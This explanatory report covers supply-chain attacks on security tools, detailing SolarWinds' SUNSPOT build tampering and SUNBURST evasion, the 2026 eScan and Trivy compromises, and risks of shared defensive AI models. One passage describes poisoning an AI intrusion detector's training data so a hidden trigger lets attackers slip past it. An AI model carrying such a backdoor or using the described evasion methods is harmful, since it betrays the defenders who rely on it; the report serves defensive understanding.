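# Supply-chain compromise of security tools, from SolarWinds to shared defensive AI models

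## What is a supply-chain compromise, and why do attackers want security tools?

A supply-chain compromise is an attack that reaches its victims through a supplier they trust, usually in that supplier's software or updates. The attacker breaks into a software company, adds malicious code to a product, and waits for customers to install it. Because customers choose to run the product, the code gets past firewalls that would stop an outside attacker. *Defending Against Software Supply Chain Attacks* (2021), a guide from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, includes NotPetya as an early example. In 2017 Russian hackers targeting Ukraine spread this malware through tax accounting software popular there, and it disrupted shipping, finance and healthcare around the world. In the best-known case, from 2020, intruders hid a way into customers' networks inside updates from SolarWinds, a US maker of network-management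 software.

Attackers used to rely mostly on known flaws that organisations had not patched, and the standard advice was to install updates quickly. That advice still holds, but CISA's *Securing the Software Supply Chain* (2023) warns that supply-chain compromise undermines trust in the patching systems that protect against the older attacks. A customer who stops installing updates out of caution is exposed to every flaw the updates would have fixed.

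### One update, from source code to installation

A routine update to an antivirus product starts as source code, the text that programmers write. A programmer corrects a fault, a colleague reviews the correction, and the vendor stores the new code on a server. Buyers of commercial software rarely get to see this code, so they trust that every change came from someone entitled to make it. The vendor trusts this too, and is sometimes wrong. SLSA's *Supply chain threats*, part of a public framework for protecting software against tampering, describes how an attacker broke into the server that held the source code of PHP, a programming language used for websites, and inserted two malicious changes. Much of a product's code also comes from outside the vendor, because programmers routinely build free, publicly available code into commercial products. In 2018, researchers found 12 malicious packages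 in the main public library for the Python language, some with names one typo away from that of a popular package.

The next link is the build system, the machines that turn source code into the finished program. It produces a file of machine instructions that is very hard for a person to read, and the customer trusts that this file matches the source. SolarWinds was compromised at this link. The attacker's implant added malicious behaviour during each build, so rereading the stored source would have revealed nothing wrong. Scanning the source for flaws does not help either because, according to SLSA, the code can change at any later link and the customer may run something other than what the vendor scanned. For most software today, securely tracing a finished program back to its source is difficult if not impossible.

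The vendor then signs the file (explained below) and places it on the update channel, the servers and procedures that deliver new versions to customers. Customers trust that only the vendor can put files on those servers. At Codecov, whose tool measures how thoroughly programmers have tested their code, an attacker used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file to the storage area from which users downloaded directly.

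Security tools usually install updates without anyone's involvement. Microsoft (2026) told customers of Defender for Endpoint, its security product for businesses, that updates would now come through the company's general update service, would seldom need a restart, and required no action from those already using that service. Updates have to be fast because new malware appears constantly. Administrators can still test each update on a few spare machines first, but this shows only whether the machines keep working, so malicious code that stays inactive for its first weeks will pass.

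### What a signature proves

Code signing attaches a cryptographic mark showing that a program came from the holder of a particular key. Cooper, Feldman and Witte (2018), in *Protecting Software Integrity Through Code Signing*, a bulletin from the US standards institute NIST, divide the work among a developer, a signer and a verifier. The signer generates two linked keys, keeps the private one secret and gives the public one to a certification authority, an organisation that checks the signer's identity and issues a certificate tying name to key. For each release the signer computes a hash of the file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character, and combines it with the private key to make the signature. In symbols, for a file *f* with fingerprint *H(f)*:

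signature = Sign(private key, *H(f)*)

result = Verify(public key, *H(f)*, signature)

The customer's computer recomputes *H(f)* from the file it received and runs the second line, which returns yes or no. A yes shows that nobody has altered the file since it was signed and that whoever signed it held the private key. The result does not depend on what the program does when it runs, because that is not an input to the calculation.

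An attacker can get a valid signature on a harmful file in several ways. The quietest is to add the harmful code before the vendor signs the file, because the vendor then signs it through its normal process. An attacker can also steal the vendor's private key. Malicious code signed with a stolen key appears to come from the legitimate publisher, according to Microsoft's *Managing the Digital Signature or Code Signing Keys*. Other criminals obtain certificates by fraud. According to Microsoft's *Exposing Fox Tempest* (2026), the Fox Tempest group abused Microsoft's own signing service and sold signatures to other criminals, including ransomware distributors. Microsoft revoked more than a thousand certificates and moved against the operation in May 2026.

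Signing still stops a third party from altering a file on its way to the customer, which remains a real danger. But Microsoft's *Everything you need to know about Authenticode code signing*, a guide to the Windows signing system, says that malicious files can also be signed and that users must also rely on the publisher's reputation. In a supply-chain compromise, the attacker exploits the reputation of an honest vendor.

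### What sets security tools apart

All of the above applies to an accounting program as much as to an antivirus product, but the two differ in what the code can do once it is on the machine.

Many Windows security products run partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where code has the highest level of trust. Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) gives the reasons. Kernel code can observe the whole system, including every file and program as it opens, and can collect information on network traffic. It can also load early in the start-up sequence, before malware that hides there, and resist removal even by an intruder with administrator rights. These abilities are just as useful to an attacker who controls the product.

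Security tools have enough control over computers to cause widespread damage even by accident. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed more than 8 million Windows devices, according to CRN's *Upcoming Microsoft Security, Resilience Updates*. The update caused an invalid memory read in a kernel driver. When an ordinary application makes this error, it crashes alone and restarts, but a kernel driver crashes the whole computer.

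The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination*, which the US Commerce Department issued in June 2024, describes what an antivirus vendor could do on purpose. It barred the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software in the United States. The Bureau reasoned that antivirus software, because it works in the kernel, could inspect data stored on a device or passing through it. The vendor could push malicious tools through updates. Without sending any malicious code, it could also withhold detection updates from chosen customers and leave them open to attacks it knew about. Kaspersky denied that it could purposefully obtain sensitive data on Americans. The Bureau rested its public case on what Russian law could compel the company to do, which does not apply to vendors elsewhere, but its technical reasoning applies to any vendor with the same access, including an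 honest one with an intruder in its network.

Security tools can give attackers passwords and keys as well as kernel access. Trivy, a free scanner from Aqua Security, looks for known flaws in software packages. Many organisations run it inside the CI/CD pipeline, the automated process that tests, builds and releases their software and often holds passwords and keys. When attackers published tampered versions of Trivy in March 2026, Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) told users to assume that their cloud passwords, access keys and pipeline secrets had been compromised. Docker, which runs a large public store of packaged software, added that some common ways of setting up Trivy give it administrator-level control of the whole machine.

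Other scanners may also miss a compromised security tool. Two antivirus products on one computer tend to interfere with each other, so vendors tell customers to exclude each from the other's scans. Microsoft's instructions for moving to Defender include adding each product to the other's exclusion list. Trellix's *Third party antivirus software considerations* strongly recommends the same, for speed, compatibility and fewer duplicate alerts. This is sensible administration, but if an attacker tampers with one product, the other may be configured to ignore its files.

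Attackers also want security tools for the access they provide. CISA notes that antivirus and IT-management products are typically installed on every system in a network, including the servers that control everyone's accounts, and that they communicate often with their vendor. An attacker who gets into such a product doesn't have to work from an ordinary laptop towards the important machines, because the product is already on them.

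Microsoft is trying to reduce security products' reliance on kernel code. Microsoft's *What's next*, from November 2026, announced the general release of a Windows platform that lets security products observe and block activity without kernel code of their own. Sophos and Bitdefender planned their first products on it for the end of 2026, and most other large vendors planned theirs for the first half of 2027. CrowdStrike has talked about adding to its kernel-level protection, not giving it up. Elastic Security Labs' *Windows Endpoint Security Platform* is an early examination of the platform's limits. The change should make another crash on the scale of the one in 2024 less likely. It protects less against a malicious update, because a product on the new platform can still watch files and programs across the machine and decide which to block.

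### A breached tool and a flawed tool

News reports often confuse vulnerabilities with supply-chain compromises. A vulnerability is a mistake in a product that an attacker can exploit. In August 2026, for example, WinFuture's *Angriffsziel Microsoft Defender* (2026) described a demonstration in which Check Point Research got around Microsoft Defender by using one of Defender's own drivers, validly signed by Microsoft. Such a flaw is serious, but an attacker must first reach each victim's machine by some other route, and the vendor can fix the flaw with an update.

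When attackers breach a vendor, the product itself may have no flaw. Docker stresses that nobody exploited a bug in Trivy. The attackers stole publishing credentials and uploaded their own versions under Aqua Security's name, and Docker's systems could not tell those uploads from the company's normal activity. In this kind of attack, the vendor's own update channel delivers the malicious version, so customers are compromised by installing an update, which is the usual way to fix a security problem. They then have to remove the bad version, go back to a good one, and replace every password the tool could have seen.

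Supply-chain attacks vary in how much skill and time they take. In 2021 CISA judged that they usually required strong technical skill and long commitment, though it acknowledged that criminals managed some of the simpler kinds. The SolarWinds intruders fit CISA's general description, since they stayed in the company's network for months. Stealing a working password to a popular tool's publishing account can take much less time.

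### Defensive AI models

Security teams now use AI models, called defensive AI models, for part of their work.

In alert triage, a model sorts the warnings from monitoring systems, because a large organisation gets more each day than its analysts can read. A run of failed logins is probably a forgotten password, but a successful login from an unfamiliar country a minute later needs urgent attention. Vulnerability finding means searching software for flaws before attackers do. In 2024 Google's AI agent Big Sleep found an exploitable memory error in the database program SQLite before the faulty version was released. In code review, a model reads each proposed change to a program and comments on it. Anthropic released a tool in 2025 that does this for security flaws. In automated response, software acts on signs of an attack, for example by disconnecting a laptop that seems to have ransomware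 and locking its owner's account. Elastic, the company behind Elastic Security Labs, is among the vendors that sell alert triage, and it combines triage and response in one automated workflow.

A model that only advises carries different risks from one that can act. When a model only advises, a person decides whether to follow its recommendation. A model that acts needs permission to lock accounts, isolate machines or change code, so whoever controls the model has those permissions too. Human review of a model's advice is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, though. If the model puts a real intrusion at the bottom of a list of ten thousand alerts, the analyst never reaches it and has no chance to overrule the model.

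A customer's control over a model also depends on where it runs. Many customers send alerts or code over the internet to a model run by its provider, the company that trains or hosts it and controls its updates. They have no copy to inspect, or to keep when the provider replaces the model. Others download a model and run it on their own machines. They choose when to change versions, and they can use a signature or fingerprint to confirm that the file is the one the publisher released. But the file consists largely of numbers set by training, often billions of them, and nobody can tell from those numbers how the model will behave in every case. The signature is good evidence of where the model came from but, as with any other program, it is not evidence that the model is harmless.

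Organisations that use other people's AI models often have little or no view of the training data, according to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on hidden behaviour in AI models. The report gives the example of an AI intrusion detector. An attacker could poison its training data with examples that teach it to ignore network traffic containing a hidden trigger, then use that trigger to get past the detector at any time.

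Organisations that all rely on one provider's AI model are in much the same position as those that all install one vendor's antivirus product. They trust the company's materials, machines and staff, and can check little of this themselves. But a model doesn't need kernel access, and one that only gives advice may have no control over any machine. Does sharing such a model carry the same risk as sharing an antivirus product?

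## How did the SolarWinds attack reach thousands of customers?

Investigators have documented the SolarWinds attack in unusual detail, so it shows clearly how one breached supplier exposes its customers. The product involved, Orion, was network-monitoring software rather than a security tool in the narrow sense. It lets an IT department check its servers, firewalls and printers from one screen. US federal agencies used it widely to monitor activity on their networks and manage the devices on them, according to *Cybersecurity* (2022), a report by the government's auditor, GAO.

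Orion was almost as useful to an attacker as antivirus software. A program that manages other machines needs access to them, so whoever controls it starts with a map of the network and a connection to most of it. Orion ran on a server rather than in the kernel of every laptop, so the attackers still had work to do after they got in. But administrators expect a monitoring server to contact every machine, so its connections were unlikely to look suspicious.

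### Inside SolarWinds

SolarWinds' first timeline of the attack, published in January 2021, put the earliest suspicious activity in September 2019. Four months later, after investigators had reviewed terabytes of data, the company said the attackers had been inside since about January 2019 or earlier. They had used stolen credentials, read some employees' email and moved files that the company believes contained source code. The chief executive, Sudhakar Ramakrishna, said this early reconnaissance explained what the attackers were able to do in autumn 2019, TechTarget reported.

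Nobody has established how the attackers first got into SolarWinds. The company considers the most likely routes to be a previously unknown flaw in another supplier's product, bulk password guessing, or tricking an employee. The press focused more on "solarwinds123", a password for a SolarWinds download site that a researcher had found exposed publicly. Company executives told NPR's *A 'worst nightmare' cyberattack* that an intern had shared the password and that it had nothing to do with the breach. The way the attack worked supports the second claim, because an intruder with only that password might have replaced a file on the site but could not have made SolarWinds build and sign the replacement.

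In the autumn of 2019 the attackers tested whether they could get their own code into a SolarWinds product. Adam Meyers, who led the security company CrowdStrike's investigation for SolarWinds, traced the test to a fragment of code dated 12 September. The fragment only checked whether the computer had a 32-bit or a 64-bit processor and returned a zero or a one. SolarWinds shipped it to customers in the October release of Orion, and the attackers then knew that code they inserted would be included in a signed, published product.

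The attackers returned in February 2020 with the working backdoor. The first release containing it came out in March, and CISA's *Active Exploitation of SolarWinds Software* (2020) dates the affected versions from then to June. In June the attackers removed their code from SolarWinds' systems, but the infected versions stayed available. KrebsOnSecurity (2020) reported that on 15 December, two days after the attack became public, a security researcher said SolarWinds had still not taken them off its download server. The exposure window, the time between a malicious version's release and its removal, was therefore close to nine months, and for most of it the attackers were no longer tampering with SolarWinds' systems.

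### Swapping a file during the build

The attackers' tool on the SolarWinds build server has the name SUNSPOT. It ran whenever the server was on. CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT*, the main technical analysis, gives the sequence:

1. Once a second, SUNSPOT checked whether Microsoft's standard build program was running.
2. When it was, SUNSPOT read the instructions that the program had received, to see whether the product under construction was Orion.
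3. If so, it saved a copy of one source file and put its own version in that file's place, before the compiler (the program that translates source code into machine instructions) had read it.
4. When the build ended, it restored the original file and deleted the copy.

A SolarWinds programmer who opened the source file after the build would have found it unchanged, even though the finished product contained a backdoor.

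Much of SUNSPOT's design was meant to keep builds from failing, because a failed build would have led a programmer to investigate. SUNSPOT replaced the source file only if the file's fingerprint matched the one the attackers expected, since their version might not have fitted the rest of the program if the original had changed. It checked the replacement file in the same way. The attackers also wrapped their additions in instructions that silenced compiler warnings. They gave SUNSPOT an off switch that let it clean up before stopping, because stopping it halfway through a swap could have left altered code behind.

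The malicious code was never in SolarWinds' source code repository, as the company told investors on 14 December 2020 in a filing reproduced in Board Cybersecurity's *2020-12-14 SolarWinds Corp Cybersecurity Incident* (2020). The signature didn't expose the change either, because SolarWinds signed the file after the swap. In *Written Testimony of Sudhakar Ramakrishna*, Ramakrishna (2021) told a Senate committee that code signing had "proven to be inadequate".

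Comparing the finished program with its source code might have exposed the swap. SolarWinds had no such check at the time and has since added one. It also began building its software in three separate environments, each with its own logins, and comparing the results, so an intruder would have to tamper with all three in the same way to avoid detection.

SolarWinds has stressed that its build process was common throughout the industry, which suggests that the attack could be repeated on other vendors. The company has an interest in making this point, and CrowdStrike was working for SolarWinds, but CrowdStrike's findings give the argument some independent support. SUNSPOT could replace several files, although the copy that investigators recovered replaced one, and Meyers told NPR that the attackers could have reconfigured it for any number of products. But the recovered copy also had the location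 and fingerprint of a particular Orion file built into it. To reuse the tool, an attacker would first have to learn how the next vendor builds its product, which took months of undetected access at SolarWinds.

### How the backdoor stayed quiet

The security company FireEye named the backdoor SUNBURST and was the first to describe it publicly, in *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020). SUNBURST was part of an ordinary Orion component, which SolarWinds had signed on 24 March 2020 and Orion loaded as usual.

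After installation, SUNBURST did nothing for a random period of 12 to 14 days, so a week's trial on a spare machine would have shown nothing wrong. It then checked that it was running inside Orion and that the computer belonged to an organisation's managed network, which would rule out many of the isolated machines that analysts use to study suspicious files. Next, it searched the computer's programs, services and drivers for antivirus products and analysis tools. If it found certain ones, it stopped and tried again later. It also tried to disable some security services.

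If the checks passed, SUNBURST contacted the attackers by looking up an internet name. Computers constantly do this to find the numerical address for a name, so the lookup was easy to overlook. The name contained a coded version of the victim's own network name, and the attackers controlled the server that answered, so they could see from each lookup who had installed the update. Their answer could either shut the backdoor down permanently or send it to a second server for instructions.

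With those instructions, the attackers could copy and run files, gather details about the machine, restart it and turn off services. They disguised this traffic as the Orion Improvement Program, a feature Orion already used to communicate. They scattered the commands through text that looked like routine technical data, and SUNBURST stored its results in one of Orion's own settings files. Most of the servers sending the commands were in the victim's own country.

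The attackers used SUNBURST to gain initial access. FireEye found that they then preferred to use genuine passwords and normal remote access, and that they routinely removed their backdoors once they had these. By that stage, the follow-on intrusion (the attacker's active use of access at a particular customer) looked much like an employee logging in, and updating Orion to a clean version would not have ended it.

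### From 33,000 customers to about a hundred

Two official counts give the scale of the attack. SolarWinds estimated its exposure in a filing on 14 December 2020, which KrebsOnSecurity reported. The White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jen Psaki and Deputy National Security Advisor* (2021) gives the number of actual intrusions as of 17 February 2021, as stated by Deputy National Security Advisor Anne Neuberger.

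| Group | Number | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| All SolarWinds customers | more than 300,000 | KrebsOnSecurity |
| Orion customers | about 33,000 | KrebsOnSecurity |
| Customers who may have installed a backdoored version | fewer than 18,000 | KrebsOnSecurity |
| Private companies that the attackers compromised | about 100 | White House |
| US federal agencies that the attackers compromised | 9 | White House |

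The last two rows together come to roughly one in 165 of the customers in the row above them.

The figure of 18,000 counts downloads. SolarWinds acknowledged in an annual report that it cannot tell exactly how many of these customers installed an affected version of Orion, because the software runs on their own premises. Some never installed the update, and others installed it on a server with no internet access, where SUNBURST could not reach the attackers. In May 2021, SolarWinds correctly complained that the media had mistaken the 18,000 for the number of customers hacked.

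SolarWinds estimated that fewer than 100 organisations were hacked through SUNBURST, slightly below the government's total. The company had an interest in a low figure, and it worked from a sample of the name lookups described above. The government's list may also include organisations that were not hacked through SUNBURST, since Ramakrishna told the Senate that the same attackers had used other routes besides SolarWinds. In April 2021 he put the total at about 100 companies and about a dozen agencies. The companies included Microsoft, Intel and Cisco, and the agencies included the Treasury and the Pentagon. By any of these counts, the attackers actively used well under one per cent of the access they had gained.

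Customers' defences explain little of that gap. A server without internet access was safe, but most of the narrowing came from the attackers choosing whom to pursue. Neuberger called the compromise of the software "broad and indiscriminate", which fits the first stage, when everyone who updated got the same file. The attackers then became selective. Mandia (2021), in *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc*, told Congress that the intruders went after specific information and people, "as if following collection requirements". They were spies, and most Orion customers did not have the information they were looking for.

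The attackers also protected the operation by being selective. All the infected customers had the same backdoor, so one alert victim could end the attackers' access through it everywhere, as eventually happened. Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training company, guessed as an outsider that the attackers had ranked targets by the value of what they held and the skill of their defenders, then started with valuable organisations that were poor at catching intruders. SUNBURST would have made this possible, since it let the attackers identify each victim and shut the backdoor down.

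Every intrusion also took skilled labour. FireEye noted that the attackers often set up separate servers for a single victim, gave them names that matched the victim's own machines, and used different passwords to get in and to move around. An espionage team can do this for a hundred organisations, but hardly for 18,000, so it makes sense that many of the companies the attackers chose were technology firms, whose products could give them access to other organisations.

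A destructive attacker would have had less reason to be selective. The NotPetya malware of 2017 worked without anyone studying individual victims. Neuberger said the government worried less about one act of espionage than about the possibility of access on this scale becoming disruptive. The attacker's goal therefore helps determine how many customers a compromise harms.

Even customers the attackers ignored had to respond. CISA ordered federal agencies to disconnect the affected Orion products immediately, and every organisation that had installed the update had to find out whether it was one of the hundred, out of thousands, that the attackers had pursued.

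### How FireEye found it

The operation was exposed because the attackers had targeted FireEye, a company that investigates intrusions. In late November 2020, FireEye's security staff followed up an alert that an employee's account had registered a second phone to receive login codes. This is common when people buy new phones, but when staff called the employee, they learned that the employee had not registered one.

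More than a hundred FireEye employees then worked on the case almost around the clock. They found that the intruders had stolen some of the tools FireEye uses to test its customers' defences. The company announced the theft on 8 December, before it knew how the attackers had got in. After following almost every other lead, the investigators turned to their Orion server. They decompiled the whole platform, converting its machine instructions into something closer to source code, and found the implant. FireEye told SolarWinds on Saturday 12 December and published its findings the next day.

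FireEye also found that SUNBURST had a built-in kill switch. It worked with GoDaddy, where the attackers had registered the domain that SUNBURST looked up, and Microsoft, which took over the domain, to trigger the switch on infected machines that were still contacting it. This did not remove the intruders from networks where they had already established other means of access.

SUNBURST set off no alarm at FireEye, a company that sells intrusion detection. A small mistake by the attackers during the follow-on intrusion alerted the company. Mandia told the Senate that the attackers had been in the network for several months, according to Urgent Communications' *SolarWinds attackers lurked for ‘several months’ in FireEye’s network*. They would be active for three hours one day and then absent for a week.

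Few other customers could have done what FireEye did, because reading a large commercial product in decompiled form takes rare skills, and no one would try it without a strong suspicion. Mandia testified that the victims had no idea they were compromised until law enforcement or a business partner told them. The update came from the right place with a valid signature, and Orion kept working, so customers who saw nothing wrong had very little evidence of whether they were compromised.

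Two security companies noticed signs of the attack. In July 2020 Volexity found suspicious activity on a client's computers and suspected a bad SolarWinds update. It cleaned up the client's network but told neither SolarWinds nor the government, because it felt it had too little evidence. In the autumn Palo Alto Networks found a backdoor that seemed to come from Orion and investigated it with SolarWinds, but they could not identify the cause and SolarWinds closed the case. Each company had evidence from only one of the thousands of customers affected. Mandia asked Congress for a way to share such evidence quickly and confidentially, and suggested modeling it on the system that lets pilots and air traffic controllers report safety incidents without fear of punishment.

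The government also failed to detect the attack. Einstein, the system that guarded federal networks, detected known threats but did not scan software updates, NPR reported. US intelligence agencies could see little of private networks, and the attackers worked from servers they had rented inside the United States. Senator Mark Warner, who chaired the intelligence committee, said one of the most worrying aspects of the case was that nobody had detected the attack before FireEye did, despite the government's multibillion-dollar defences, according to The Washington Times (2021).

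### Russia, and the case against SolarWinds

At the February 2021 briefing, Neuberger said only that the attacker was "likely of Russian origin". By April the White House had named Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, the SVR, and announced sanctions. Russia denied involvement. GAO's report treats the attribution as confirmed, and in May 2022 FireEye's researchers attributed the attack to APT29, their label for a hacking group they already tracked.

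The code did little to help identify the attackers. Meyers had hoped for a stray comment in Russian or Chinese, but the attackers had removed anything of the kind. Mandia, who had investigated Russian intrusions for the US Air Force in the 1990s, recognised a pattern in the attackers' behaviour, which is suggestive but well short of proof. Outsiders have to rely on governments and security companies for much of the attribution. Their accounts have been consistent, though, and the attackers' patience and narrow choice of targets fit a spy service far better than a criminal gang.

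In October 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which protects investors, charged SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown, with fraud and failures of internal control. The SEC (2023) alleged that they had overstated the company's security practices and played down known risks between its 2018 stock market launch and its disclosure of the attack. SolarWinds answered that its controls had been appropriate. It also argued that the case would make companies less willing to share what they learn from an attack, much as Mandia had warned in 2021 that fear of lawsuits kept victims quiet. This argument has some merit, given how much depended on FireEye's openness. But customers cannot inspect a vendor's build system, so they have to rely on its statements about security, and they stand to lose a good deal if vendors face no penalty for false assurances.

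The courts will not settle the matter in this case, because the SEC dropped its remaining claims on 20 November 2025 with prejudice, which means it cannot bring them again (Tannenbaum, Rudawski and colleagues, *SolarWinds Dismissed*, 2025). The SEC's notice, *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), gives no reason beyond the agency's discretion and adds that the decision does not necessarily reflect its position on any other case.

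## What happens when the breached product is itself a security tool?

In 2026 attackers sent users malicious versions of three security products: the eScan antivirus in January, the Trivy scanner in March and the cPGuard server-protection suite in November. The SolarWinds intruders had spent months learning to alter the company's builds, but the 2026 attackers targeted the servers and accounts that publish updates. Customers' machines then downloaded the malicious files automatically.

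### eScan, the antivirus that could no longer update

eScan comes from MicroWorld Technologies, an Indian company that sells to businesses and home users. On 20 January 2026 someone gained access to the configuration of one of its regional update servers and put a malicious file where customers' computers look for updates. Computers that updated from that group of servers received the file for about two hours, according to the company's statement in SecurityWeek's *eScan Antivirus Delivers Malware in Supply Chain Attack*. The Hacker News (2026) reported that it was not known how the attackers had reached the server.

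The file replaced a genuine eScan component that other parts of eScan start automatically. *Supply chain attack on eScan antivirus* (2026), a detailed analysis by the rival antivirus company Kaspersky, describes three scripts that the file ran in turn.

The first script attacked eScan itself. It deleted several of the product's files, set eScan to skip the main Windows and program folders when scanning, and tried to cut the computer off from eScan's update servers. When Kaspersky ran the script on a test machine, eScan's self-protection blocked one of the changes, but the product still couldn't update. It downloaded nothing, yet showed a message that the operation had completed successfully. A later part of the malware wrote the current date into the file from which eScan displays its last update, so eScan would have looked up to date to a user who checked.

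The second script disabled the Windows feature that lets antivirus products inspect scripts before they run. The third, like SUNBURST, searched the computer for analysis tools and other security products, and stopped if it found any on its list, which included Kaspersky's. Otherwise it installed a program that contacted the attackers' servers for more code. The attackers set up two separate ways for this program to restart, so deleting one would have left the other.

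Blocking updates made the attack much harder to clean up because MicroWorld could not send the affected computers a corrected file, as a vendor normally can. Some customers had to contact the company for a repair program and install it by hand, according to Help Net Security's *eScan AV supply chain compromise* (2026).

Researchers disagree about the file's signature. Kaspersky calls it fake and invalid. Infosecurity Magazine (2026), reporting findings from the security company Morphisec, wrote that the attackers had allegedly signed the malicious packages with a compromised eScan certificate, which made them look legitimate. A BleepingComputer article, which the forum user andytan (2026) reposted in *eScan confirms update server breached to push malicious update*, may explain the difference. The signature appears to use eScan's certificate, but Windows and VirusTotal, a service that checks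 files with many scanners, show it as invalid. The attackers may have copied the signature from a genuine eScan file, though nobody has confirmed this. The name on the certificate would then be real, but verification would fail because the fingerprint inside the signature would not match the new file.

The two accounts imply different failures. If the attackers could sign files with MicroWorld's private key, a signature check would have let the malware through, and customers should stop trusting the certificate, as Morphisec advised. If the signature was invalid, a check before installation would have stopped the file, so eScan's updater either made no check or ignored the result. The evidence favours the second account, because Windows and VirusTotal both reject the signature and anyone with the file can repeat the test.

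MicroWorld will not say how many customers received the file, only that they were a small subset. Kaspersky found hundreds of machines that had encountered the malware, mostly in India, Bangladesh, Sri Lanka and the Philippines. The real number is probably higher, because Kaspersky can see only computers that run its own products, and few people run two antivirus products at once. Morphisec said the attack had targeted all of its customers who used eScan. *When Security Software Becomes the Threat* (2026), by the security company Dream, reports that Dream found the compromise in "national environments in Southeast Asia" and saw signs of deliberate targeting.

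The two companies also dispute the harm. Morphisec described a backdoor that gave full remote access. MicroWorld told SecurityWeek that it had found no further malware downloads, stolen data or remote access, and that it was consulting lawyers about Morphisec's account. The published analyses mostly describe what the malware could do and give little evidence of what the attackers did with it.

Both companies claim to have noticed the attack first. MicroWorld says its own monitoring and customer reports alerted it on 20 January, and that it isolated the affected servers within an hour and took its whole update system offline for more than eight hours. Morphisec says it detected the malware on customers' machines the same day. According to Kaspersky, MicroWorld contained the incident on 21 January, after Morphisec had informed it. MicroWorld also says distribution lasted only two hours. If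 that is right, somebody stopped it on the 20th, which favours MicroWorld's account, but the figure has the same source as the account it supports.

Kaspersky thought users had been lucky. The attackers could have tried to put code in the kernel, but they used ordinary programs and scheduled tasks, which other security products can spot fairly easily.

### Trivy and the credentials that still worked

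The attack on Trivy, Aqua Security's free scanner, began in late February 2026. Trivy's programmers keep its code on GitHub, a website that can also run the automated pipelines that test and release it. Attackers exploited a mistake in how the project had set up these pipelines and extracted a privileged access token, which works as a password for programs.

On 1 March the Trivy team disclosed this first intrusion and replaced its credentials, but it missed some. According to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), the attackers kept access through credentials that were still valid. They used these credentials on 19 March.

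Many Trivy users never install the scanner themselves. Their pipelines call trivy-action, a ready-made step that runs a scan, or setup-trivy, which installs the program. A pipeline usually specifies a version by its tag, a label that points to one recorded state of the code. By default, anyone with the right access on GitHub can point an existing tag at different code, though people tend to treat version numbers as fixed. At about 17:43 UTC, the attackers moved nearly all of trivy-action's tags, and all seven of setup-trivy's, to versions containing their own code. Microsoft (2026) notes that every pipeline that named a moved tag ran the malicious code the next time it started.

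An organisation could therefore receive the malware without updating anything. Some of the moved tags were years old, so a pipeline kept on an old version to avoid a bad update was as exposed as a new one.

For each tag, the attackers copied the original author's name, dates and description, so the replacement for a 2021 change still appeared to come from 2021. Aqua Security found that the replacements lacked the GitHub signatures on the originals, and that each was recorded as following a change made in March 2026, whatever its own date. Someone who already suspected a problem could find these signs, but a pipeline does not check for them. GitHub's pages even showed an "Immutable" badge beside the altered versions. Aqua Security thinks the attackers may have turned on this protection after moving the tags, which would have locked the malicious versions in place.

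Aqua Security gives two totals for the compromised trivy-action tags. Its timeline and list of affected components give 76 of 77, while its description of the forgery gives 75. Microsoft also reports 76, which fits Aqua Security's statement that only one tag escaped. Aqua Security says that tag escaped because GitHub's protection against altering releases covered it, and because it already pointed to the code on which the attackers based their replacements, so moving it might have drawn attention to the newest release. Only the first reason would mean that a safeguard had worked.

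As they moved the tags, the attackers used an automated project account to start Trivy's normal release process, which published a malicious version of the program itself through the official download channels.

### A normal scan, after the theft

The malicious code in trivy-action ran before the real scan. About half of the altered script collected secrets, and the rest was Aqua Security's own scanning code. Users saw the expected scan results and a pipeline that had finished successfully.

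On machines that GitHub provides, the code read secrets from the memory of the program running the pipeline. On machines that organisations run themselves, it searched more than 50 places for credentials, including those for cloud services, databases and cryptocurrency wallets. It encrypted what it found and sent it to a server whose address resembled Aqua Security's. If sending failed, it could try to use the victim's GitHub access to create a public repository and upload the encrypted data there.

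The malicious Trivy program instead ran the theft and the real scanner at the same time. On a programmer's own computer, it also installed a component that kept checking for new instructions, so removing Trivy would not have removed the attackers' access.

Microsoft observed the pipeline attack from start to finish on machines that customers ran themselves, which independently supports Aqua Security's description.

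Aqua Security gives these exposure windows, all beginning on 19 March:

| Component | Start (UTC) | End (UTC) | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivy program | 18:22 | 21:42 | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| trivy-action | 17:43 | 05:40 on 20 March | nearly 12 hours |
| setup-trivy | 17:43 | 21:44 | about 4 hours |

According to the same account, the Trivy team identified and contained the attack at about 20:38 UTC. All three windows end later, trivy-action's by nine hours.

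On 22 March the attackers published two more malicious Trivy images (packaged copies of the program) on Docker Hub, and a few hours later they made some of Aqua Security's internal code repositories public. Aqua concluded that they had regained access after its first attempt at containment. It had already hired the incident-response company Sygnia, whose team was starting work when the new activity came to light.

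A comment in the malicious code names TeamPCP, a criminal group that security companies already knew. Aqua Security acknowledges that anyone could have written the comment, but found enough overlap with the group's earlier tools and interests to consider the claim plausible. Unit 42 (2026), the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, traces TeamPCP's history from ransomware and cryptocurrency theft to quick supply-chain attacks starting in mid-March 2026. The group looks for credentials it can use or sell, and its malware took whatever it could find from every pipeline it reached.

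### From Trivy to the European Commission

The European Commission was running a compromised version of Trivy, received through its normal software updates. On 19 March, the day of the attack, the attackers obtained a key to one of the Commission's Amazon Web Services cloud accounts, which was part of the system behind europa.eu, the EU's public website platform.

CERT-EU (2026), the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, investigated the breach and found that the attackers had started searching for more secrets on the same day. They also created a new access key for an existing user to avoid detection. The Commission's security centre received its first alerts on 24 March, about possible misuse of the account and an abnormal rise in network traffic. It cut off the attackers' access and informed CERT-EU the next day.

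CERT-EU has "high confidence" that the attackers got in through Trivy. It gives three reasons:

- The date of the theft matches the date of the Trivy attack.
- The attackers went after Amazon credentials and cloud systems, as the Trivy malware did.
- The Commission was using a compromised version of Trivy at the time.

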